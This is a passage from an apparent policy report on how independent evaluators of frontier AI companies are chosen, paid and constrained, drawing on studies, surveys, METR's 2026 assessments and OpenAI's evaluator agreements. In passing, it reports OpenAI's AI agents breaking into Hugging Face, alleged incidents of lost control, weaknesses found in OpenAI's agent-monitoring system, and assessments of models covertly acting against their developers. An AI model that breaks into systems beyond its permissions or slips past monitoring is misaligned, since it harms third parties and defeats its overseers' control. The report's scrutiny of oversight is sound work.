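| Anthropic | Trust elects a board majority; trustees may not own shares; related-party disclosure | Responsible Scaling Policy and its officer; EU Code of Practice | A ban on shares for the trust's nominees, the safety and risk committee or the responsible scaling officer |
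| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's related-party disclosures | Frontier Safety Framework and internal councils; EU Code of Practice | An outside trust or charity that elects directors |
| Meta | Related-party disclosure | White House Accord | An outside trust or charity that elects directors; a signature on the EU Code |
| xAI | SB 53's duties | Safety chapter of the EU Code; White House Accord | An outside trust or charity that elects directors |

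## Counts of how often the protections appear

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists all 831 measures proposed in 13 well-known documents on reducing AI risks. Eight of these measures, about 1%, are protections against conflicts of interest, and all eight come from three of the documents.

That figure, like most of the other counts, measures what people wrote down, so it is not a rate of adoption. A few counts come closer to measuring practice, but they cover small samples or rely on what companies say about themselves.

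### Proposals in governance documents

The 13 documents date from 2023 to 2025. They include guidance from the US standards agency NIST, a draft of the EU's Code of Practice and a California bill that the governor vetoed. Saeri and colleagues, who work mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, chose the documents for their influence, not at random. They sorted the measures into 23 types. The conflict-of-interest type covers ways of managing financial interests and company structure so that leaders can put safety ahead of profit. Its examples are limits on stakes, plans to redistribute windfall profits, protection from shareholder pressure and background checks on key staff.

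This definition is about a company's leaders. A rule against evaluators accepting contingent fees would fit better under testing and auditing, the largest type, with 127 measures in 12 documents. So the 1% figure probably excludes most proposals about evaluators.

The percentage also depends on how finely each document divides its advice. Two government documents, one from NIST and one from the UK, supplied 373 of the 831 measures, or 45%. If either had split its advice into fewer items, the share for conflicts of interest would have risen without anyone proposing a new protection. The number of documents is a better guide. Conflict-of-interest protections appeared in three of the 13, while every other type appeared in at least five. Whistleblower protections accounted for almost as few measures (ten) but appeared in seven documents.

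These counts measure how often the 13 documents recommend a protection, not how widely it has been adopted. Anthropic's ban on share ownership by its trustees counts only if one of the documents recommends it, while a proposal to limit executives' stakes counts even if no company has tried it. Saeri and colleagues made the same point about their rarer types: how often a measure appears need not reflect its importance or its rate of adoption.

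MIT researchers have since started to study what organisations do, but their work doesn't yet answer this question. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* presents preliminary results from a review of public documents from more than 150 companies, which recorded the AI risks each company responds to, such as fraud or cyberattacks. A bank with a web page about AI-assisted scams would count as responding to fraud, but the review wouldn't record whether the people who approve the bank's AI systems own shares in the supplier. The review also didn't cover the developers of the most capable models or what organisations do privately, and Thompson listed both as gaps.

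The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a separate, larger project that also covers documents. MIT and a research centre at Georgetown University sorted more than 1,000 laws, policies and similar texts by risk, sector, legal status and other categories. The named categories do not include conflict of interest. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs these projects, lists no dataset of the protections that organisations have put in place.

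### What evaluation reports disclose

If an evaluator's report says who chose the evaluator, who paid and what ties the staff had, that is some evidence of practice. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked for this information in 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between October 2023 and February 2025. Developers wrote 13, and outside bodies such as METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes wrote the other seven.

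The researchers scored each of the 20 reports from 0 to 2 on several features, where 0 meant no information, 1 minimal information and 2 a comprehensive account. One feature, integrity, covers how the auditors were selected and paid, their conflicts of interest and their contracts. Only three reports scored above 0 on integrity, and all three scored 1. These mostly described contracts with the people who provided human baselines, the scores that a model's results are compared with, and included little about the team running the evaluation.

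All three came from developers: two from Google and one from Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The seven outside reports all scored zero, even though outside evaluators have the most to gain from showing that they are independent. The researchers scored only what was in each report, so they didn't count policies published elsewhere, such as METR's refusal of payment from AI companies, which is on its website. A zero therefore doesn't mean that the evaluator had a conflict or lacked a policy.

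The reports disclosed more about the auditors themselves. Twelve of the 20 described the auditors' expertise, but only three gave their background, where a past job at the developer would appear. Seven specified the auditors' resources or access. Four disclosed whether anyone had reviewed the work before publication.

Staufer and colleagues also scored 25 research papers on what an audit should report and 21 governance frameworks, a group that included laws, voluntary standards and companies' own safety policies. The results for the integrity feature were:

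| What they scored | Number with anything on selection, pay or conflicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers recommending what to report | 11 of 25 | 44% |
| Governance frameworks asking for disclosure | 8 of 21 | 38% |
| Evaluation reports disclosing it | 3 of 20 | 15% |

The gap between the first two rows is too small to mean much in samples of this size, but the drop to the third row is bigger.

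Of the six legal regimes in the sample, only the EU's had a provision for this kind of disclosure. The researchers scored the AI Act together with a draft of the Code of Practice, not the final Code. Among the six company policies, Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's scored on the feature, while Microsoft's, OpenAI's and xAI's did not. Two of Google's four reports scored zero, but this doesn't show that Google broke its own policy, because the version the researchers scored dates from February 2025, after all four reports.

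Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten people who design, write or use evaluations. One suggested that evaluators leave this information out because they run out of time or believe that the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work. Interviewees also pointed out that outside evaluators get access to unreleased models only if the developer agrees. An evaluator may also need the developer's agreement to publish the terms of its engagement.

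The scoring is crude, as the researchers acknowledged, and it predates both AEF-1 and the Illinois audit law. Repeating the count on reports from 2026 would be one of the easiest ways to find out whether the new rules have changed anything.

### How often a second party reports a result

Disclosure matters less if someone else can check the result. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published test results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. In 51.9% of the groups of results that came from several organisations, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

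These differences alone are not evidence of bias, because two honest testers can get different scores if they word the questions differently or give the model more time to think. Most published results omit the settings needed to determine the cause. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, and developers filled in 0.0%.

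Reuel and colleagues recorded whether each result came from the developer, a third party or a collaboration, but not the financial ties between them. A contractor that earns most of its income from the developer and a nonprofit that refuses the developer's fees could both count as third parties. The 98.2% figure is therefore best read as measuring how rarely readers can check one party's results against another's, and so how often they must rely on a tester whose interests they may not know.

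### What developers told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains the most recent count that directly covers evaluators' ties. The US nonprofit published it in July, and it covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. The institute also sent each company a survey, which for the first time asked them to describe their financial ties, governance ties and commercial relationship with each outside evaluator.

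Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The answers below are about the most capable model each company had released at the time.

| Developer | Outside testers it named | Ties and payment | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Sorted some evaluators by type of tie; gives free credits to all as needed | Needs to approve publication of pre-release results; has the final say on its own system card |
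| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Pays for evaluations; payment doesn't depend on the conclusions | Publishes its own summary and has the final say on it |
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute; refers to its system cards for more | No answer shown | Evaluators may publish after review and possible redaction; Anthropic also publishes a summary |
| Meta | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | No answer shown | No answer shown |
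| Z.ai | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Only two of the nine companies gave any account of evaluators' ties, and OpenAI's is the more informative. It listed three bodies with which it has no financial ties: METR, the UK institute and CAISI, the US government's testing centre. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate the model directly because METR was short of capacity. Apart from METR, OpenAI named seven organisations as testers of GPT-5.5, and only the two government institutes are on that list. OpenAI said that Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular have no governance ties to it, but left them off its lists of bodies without financial ties and without material commercial dependency. Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which tried to break the model's safeguards, aren't on any of the lists.

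The lists also depend on what counts as a financial tie. OpenAI gives evaluators free credits for its models and doesn't consider these a financial incentive, because evaluators use them mainly for the evaluations. But METR uses some of its free tokens for its own research and engineering, so it would fail a strict ban on financial ties, though its tie is much smaller than that of a firm that depends on fees for its income.

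Google DeepMind's survey answers seem inconsistent. It answered yes when asked whether it had commissioned independent organisations, which the survey defined as having no financial or governance ties to the company. It named three, but also said that it pays for evaluations. It presumably used "independent" more loosely, to mean free to reach their own conclusions. It also said that it checks evaluators' governance and commercial dependency beforehand, but didn't say what result would rule an evaluator out.

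None of the three companies that answered the survey's question about publication chose the option saying they had committed in advance to reproduce an evaluator's own report without redactions.

The institute's reviewers concluded that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and they treated developers' payments as a limit on independence. By that demanding standard, no company's financial audit would be fully independent either, since the client pays for it. But accountants must follow the separation and rotation rules described earlier, while an AI evaluator that takes a fee may be bound only by its own policy.

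### Grades for governance

The index's letter grades are less useful for this subject than its survey. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and failed the other four companies. Three of the four indicators behind these grades are about whistleblowing and only one is about company structure, and the reviewers could weigh them as they liked. Anthropic's B is therefore little help in judging whether the members of its safety and risk committee should own shares.

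Whistleblowing is relevant to conflicts of interest because colleagues may notice undisclosed ones. Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details or published related material, such as an anonymous hotline. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on parts of the process after a report, including standards for investigating it.

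Five of the nine had published a safety framework. The reviewers commented on who can overrule whom under these frameworks, which matters when a release is profitable. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override the internal group that advises on safety, and said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They found that xAI's framework didn't define who makes the decision.

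The institute's reviews of Anthropic illustrate the difference between rules and practice. Under safety frameworks, where the institute graded written commitments, reviewers gave Anthropic credit for promising outside reviews of its risk reports and checks on its compliance. Under risk assessment, where it graded what companies had done, a reviewer complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". These assessments can both be accurate if Anthropic has made the promises but not yet carried them out.

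The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what the companies told it. It also has a modest interest of its own, because one of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered its survey. It chose reviewers partly for their lack of conflicts, though one reviewer, David Krueger, was a founding research director at the UK institute that tests several of these companies' models. Finding seven experts with no such history would be hard in a field this small.

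### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's law on hiring software is the best test so far of requiring independent audits of AI systems and public access to the results. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to job applicants from 13.

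The study can't show whether the 95% of employers that posted no audit were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself, at least initially, whether its software influences hiring decisions enough to need one. A company whose recruiters can overrule its scoring tool may decide that the law doesn't apply and post nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish that company from one that uses no such tool or one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues named this problem "null compliance".

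The same discretion may also skew which audits are published. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from one group with how often it selects people from the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but employers that received bad results could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it, and the public might never see those audits. A strict rule on the auditor's independence does not prevent this kind of selection, because it stems from the employer's interests.

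*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) reported that New York City's consumer-protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies under the same law and found at least 17 potential cases, so a low official count of violations may mainly reflect how thoroughly officials checked.

Neither study measured whether the auditors met the law's independence rules. That would require knowing whether each auditor had ever worked on the tool and what the auditor owned during the audit, and posted summaries of the results don't have to include this information.

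### What the counts leave out

| Count | Sample | Period | Finding | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 831 measures in 13 documents | 2023–2025 | 8 measures, in 3 documents | Adoption; most rules for evaluators |
| Staufer and colleagues | 20 evaluation reports | October 2023 to February 2025 | 3 had minimal information | Policies published elsewhere |
| Staufer and colleagues | 21 governance frameworks | Up to early 2025 | 8 asked for disclosure | Whether anyone complied |
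| Reuel and colleagues | 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks | Published 2026 | 98.2% of pairings had one reporting party | Money and other ties |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, 5 survey responses | Up to June 2026 | 2 described evaluators' ties | Whether the answers are true |
| Wright and colleagues | 391 employers | Published 2024 | 18 posted audits | Whether the law applied; auditors' independence |

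The samples overlap, so the counts are not independent. Saeri and colleagues coded 13 documents, including the Future of Life Institute's 2024 index and the draft EU Code. The draft Code is also in Staufer and colleagues' sample.

These counts don't cover how often evaluators recuse people with conflicts from assessments, how many safety staff own shares in their employer, how long people wait before moving between developers and evaluators, or how often developers use redaction rights to cut something embarrassing. They also don't show how much of the field's money comes from developers, their staff or investors with large holdings in them. Transluce publishes the share of its own funding that comes from developers and their staff, but that figure can't be generalised to other organisations.

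A proper count would not be a huge job. Someone could ask the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members and the White House Accord's six signatories the same questions: what share of their income comes from developers, who decides on recusals, how many recusals there were last year, and how many people on each assessment had worked for the company under test. But replying would be voluntary, and the organisations with the most embarrassing answers would have the strongest reason not to.

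## What the 2026 assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

Staufer and colleagues scored seven outside reports, all from February 2025 or earlier. The evaluators wrote nothing in them about who had selected or paid them, or what ties they had to the developer. By 2026, METR was stating near the top of its reports what the developer could remove. METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November, show much more clearly which protections evaluators get in practice.

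### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents based on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. The main one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The other, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), checks part of a risk report that Anthropic published in August.

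KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic itself invited METR to review its data and interview its staff while the company prepared to sell shares to the public. The share sale gave Anthropic a large stake in the result, but it isn't obvious which result it would have preferred, because a finding that its research had sped up could both attract investors and alarm regulators.

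METR took no payment for the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and worked from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly six person-months. It held about fifteen interviews with staff and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also saw results for models Anthropic hadn't yet released. By comparison, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, described the work as separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic promised in September, so those evaluators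 may get different terms.

METR also completed the AEF-1 checklist. It accurately answered "No" to the question about people who simultaneously work for the developer or a competitor, and it reportedly disclosed that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. This partly supports the Forum's side of the argument with Bak-Coleman, because an evaluator that takes the general duty seriously reported a tie that the specific question does not cover.

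Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, though. On a team this small, one evaluator could have done a large part of the work. To judge how much the conflict mattered, a reader would need to know when the talks began, which parts of the assessment that person worked on, and whether colleagues rechecked those parts.

METR's conclusions don't suggest that its team was trying to please Anthropic. It found that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Still, the team's job talks could have softened its criticism, and nobody can know what a team without that conflict would have written.

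### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's reports. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The Illinois audit law allows developers to redact information only on listed grounds.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It stated that the table and its notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

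Despite the redactions, METR could publish its main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It could publish less of the detail behind that figure. thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration from continuing. METR reported that it had seen no evidence of major obstacles over the next twelve months, but said that its understanding of the question had changed several times during the assessment and that it wasn't confident in the answer. Readers can therefore see little of the evidence for a forecast that matters a great deal for policy.

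Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A second reader is most useful when, as here, competent people might disagree about the same data. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic described the redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." McCandlish explained further in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.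 He thought Anthropic had made the right call, and said the company was still assessing the pros and cons and would soon publish its own analysis.

Both reasons are plausible, but they call for the same cuts, so outsiders can't tell how much the safety reason contributed. McCandlish is a large shareholder, and a rival that learned how Anthropic had doubled its pace could reduce the value of his stake. He may be sincere, and someone without shares might have removed the same passages, but outsiders could have trusted that person's explanation more easily.

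Anthropic could have kept its secrets from competitors and still had METR's conclusions checked. For example, it could have given the full version to the UK's AI Security Institute and asked whether the conclusions followed from the evidence. Platforms already do something similar with regulators under the EU's Digital Services Act. A government institute doesn't compete with Anthropic, so neither of the company's reasons is a strong argument against this.

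An evaluator can also assess the redactions. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had access to the unredacted original and judged Anthropic's cuts by their scope, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether they reasonably balanced Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they were material. The November cuts, by contrast, were to METR's own report, so METR had a stake in how readers saw them.

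### METR's other terms in 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. The companies' power over the evidence was similar to what Anthropic had in the autumn, but they appear to have used it much more sparingly.

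A month later, METR (2026) put a "note on independence" at the top of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. Approval is a broader power than redaction, since OpenAI could in principle have refused the whole post. Lawyers can check a post for trade secrets, but it is odd to also require approval from a communications team, whose job is to protect the company's reputation.

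The terms of the next project were tighter still in one respect. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the conditions:

- The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff.
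- OpenAI's people accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.
- OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information.
- METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

The last condition is the worst of these for readers, because they can't learn from the evaluators whether OpenAI removed anything from the pilot summary. Readers of METR's Anthropic report at least know that most of the key evidence is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

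AI companies worry that an evaluator's staff could take proprietary information to a rival, as Reuters reported in October. The security conditions reduce that risk by requiring escorts and company laptops, but they also let the developer see what the evaluators are looking at, which could make an employee less willing to talk.

METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. METR took no compensation for this work. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff and one Redwood researcher initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Because OpenAI controlled the return visits, the team needed its goodwill halfway through investigating the company's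 own failure, though they still published a report that embarrassed it.

METR's terms roughly fit the tradeoff between independence and access that Bogen described. In the pilot and the Anthropic assessment, METR got unusually deep access, but the public saw little of the evidence. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation is an exception, since METR got fairly ordinary access to the model and still needed approval for the entire post. METR does consistently make one easy disclosure, labeling each assessment on its website either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The second label mostly appears beside Chinese models that anyone can download.

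### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company depend on its employees to explain the data and point out what is missing. On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before published a letter to its safety leadership. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced his posts about the dismissal. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents'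 reasoning.

Balesni, who was also involved in the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations." According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and he denied doing so. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

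OpenAI gave a different account, saying an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length, it described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It declined to debate the details in public because it generally keeps employment matters private.

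thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI dismissed the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. So both sides seem to agree that contact with evaluators was a factor in the dismissals. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule, and outsiders can't settle that without knowing what the researchers shared, with whom, and what OpenAI had authorised. Korbak's job required him to give METR information, so it may have been hard to tell authorised sharing from unauthorised sharing. OpenAI says its policies were clear.

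Whoever is right, an employee who watched this happen has a reason to say less to the next evaluator. AEF-1's rules on control and conflicts don't address this, because they cover the evaluator's interests, not those of the people it interviews. A developer could reduce employees' fear of speaking by stating in writing what they may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

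The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but less than six weeks later OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying these efforts also support its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord is much easier to satisfy than Altman's promise because it doesn't specify how much access an assessor should have.

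OpenAI selected all four, and their terms differ a great deal.

**Apollo Research** has the most detailed published terms. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could covertly act against their developers' intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. Under the publication conditions that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

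Under a separate condition, Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's logs. If it found no logs and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions. The condition protects OpenAI from careless remarks and rumours, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of facts that only its employees know, which may include why a manager overruled a safety team.

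METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

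**Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment. It will see selected models and results, and OpenAI approves in advance which of its researchers Transluce can speak to. Transluce won't be able to publish results for models that exist only inside OpenAI. The two plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would get deeper access and information about how test results affect release decisions.

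**Goodfire** will use its own software platform to monitor training runs and help find the causes of unwanted behaviour. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This sounds more like commercial work than assurance work, and thezvi thought it looked a lot like contracting for OpenAI. Goodfire can reasonably do such work, but it doesn't deserve the same weight as an independent assessment. Goodfire also has unusual ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, an approach Goodfire is said to have turned down, and Anthropic is one of its investors.

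Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team may speak to. (The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) A developer has good reason to vet people who will see its source code, but the same power would let it reject a researcher who had previously written a harsh report. An assessor that expected this might not propose her.

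OpenAI also has a legal interest in what the assessors publish. California sued the company the week of the announcement over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents of lost control, including the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor's finding about how OpenAI monitors its agents could be used as evidence in that case.

### Who pays the four assessors

METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments. Fewer details are public for the other three, so their general policies are the best guide. Apollo normally asks clients to pay fair market value, so it is probably charging OpenAI. Transluce had done no paid evaluations as of 3 November, thirteen days before the announcement. Its policy would let it accept a fee from OpenAI if both disclosed it. Goodfire is a company and uses its own product in the work, so a fee would be unsurprising.

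OpenAI set out its earlier approach to outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). According to Stan Ventures, a weak secondary source, the company compensates them with money or subsidised computing that doesn't depend on the results. This would rule out contingent fees, but assessors could still hope to be hired again. Transluce in particular has reason to hope so, because a second, deeper assessment is planned for early 2027. OpenAI could resolve the question of pay by adding one sentence about each assessor.

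### The argument over "employee-like access"

Many AI safety researchers said that the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before speaking substantively with that employee. An employee with something awkward to report is unlikely to go ahead on those terms, especially after the October dismissals.

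METR had said in October that evaluators running independent experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Balesni claimed that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already made the commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

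The bigger gap, in thezvi's view, was that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considered such checks an evaluator's main function. He was still glad the work was happening, because nobody had forced OpenAI to do it and the partners were credible. Nathan Calvin, who also criticized METR's narrow scope, considered the projects reasonable if they turn out to be a first step.

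OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for a statement about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

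The point about standards is only partly right. No regulator has set any, but the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce chairs, had published its minimum conditions for embedded evaluators two months earlier. A lack of standards also doesn't explain the difference between what Altman promised and what OpenAI announced, because a company doesn't need an industry standard to know what its own employees can see. The better defence is that this is a first phase, and the access OpenAI offers in 2027 will be a fair test of that.

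### The terms side by side

| Assessment | Who chose the evaluator | Payment and known ties | Access and contact with staff | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | METR ran it; four companies agreed to take part | No compensation; free tokens | Internal models and non-public evidence | Companies approved the release of non-public evidence; no editorial control |
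| METR and Redwood, monitoring pilot | OpenAI agreed to host them | METR takes no compensation; Redwood's terms unclear | Code, documents and some technical staff, with escorts | Broad public summary; OpenAI could redact; evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face | OpenAI let them in and invited them back twice | METR unpaid; Redwood's terms unclear | Six days on site with internal records | Public report; redaction terms unclear |
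| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited METR | No compensation; free tokens; one evaluator reportedly in job talks | Eleven weeks; internal data; about fifteen interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Probably paid, not confirmed | Six people for four months; approved staff | Two reports; no redaction merely for unfavourable findings; attestation rule |
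| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | No compensation | One training run | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear; 6% of 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees | Six weeks; selected models; approved staff | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear; OpenAI reportedly considered buying it; Anthropic is an investor | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

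### What nobody outside can check

Almost everything in the table comes from the developer or the evaluator. METR reported one evaluator's job discussions, but no outsider can confirm that there were no others. Anthropic's recruiters would know, but Anthropic has no duty to compare their records with METR's staff list. Shares owned by an evaluator's relatives are just as hard to check.

METR alone decided which redactions were important enough to describe. It has a good record of volunteering unwelcome facts, and most readers will reasonably trust it. But only METR and Anthropic have seen the evidence behind its assurance that the descriptions cover everything important, and METR hopes to work with Anthropic again.

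Other omissions would not be visible in a report. If OpenAI vetoes a proposed member of Apollo's team, readers may never learn her name. If an evaluator softens a sentence before submitting a draft because it expects the developer to object, the developer has nothing to redact. An employee who decides in November to keep quiet because of what happened in October would not be included in interview counts.

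Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can ask for a redaction because information is confidential, but may not ask because it is unfavourable. The first real test will come when Apollo finds something that is both, since the published terms don't identify who decides if the two disagree about OpenAI's motive. Apollo could make the rule easier to check by publishing with its reports how many redactions OpenAI requested, how many Apollo accepted, how many attestations OpenAI declined and how many proposed team members OpenAI turned down. These numbers wouldn't reveal anything about how OpenAI builds its models.

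## Cases where an evaluator's ties to a developer were disputed

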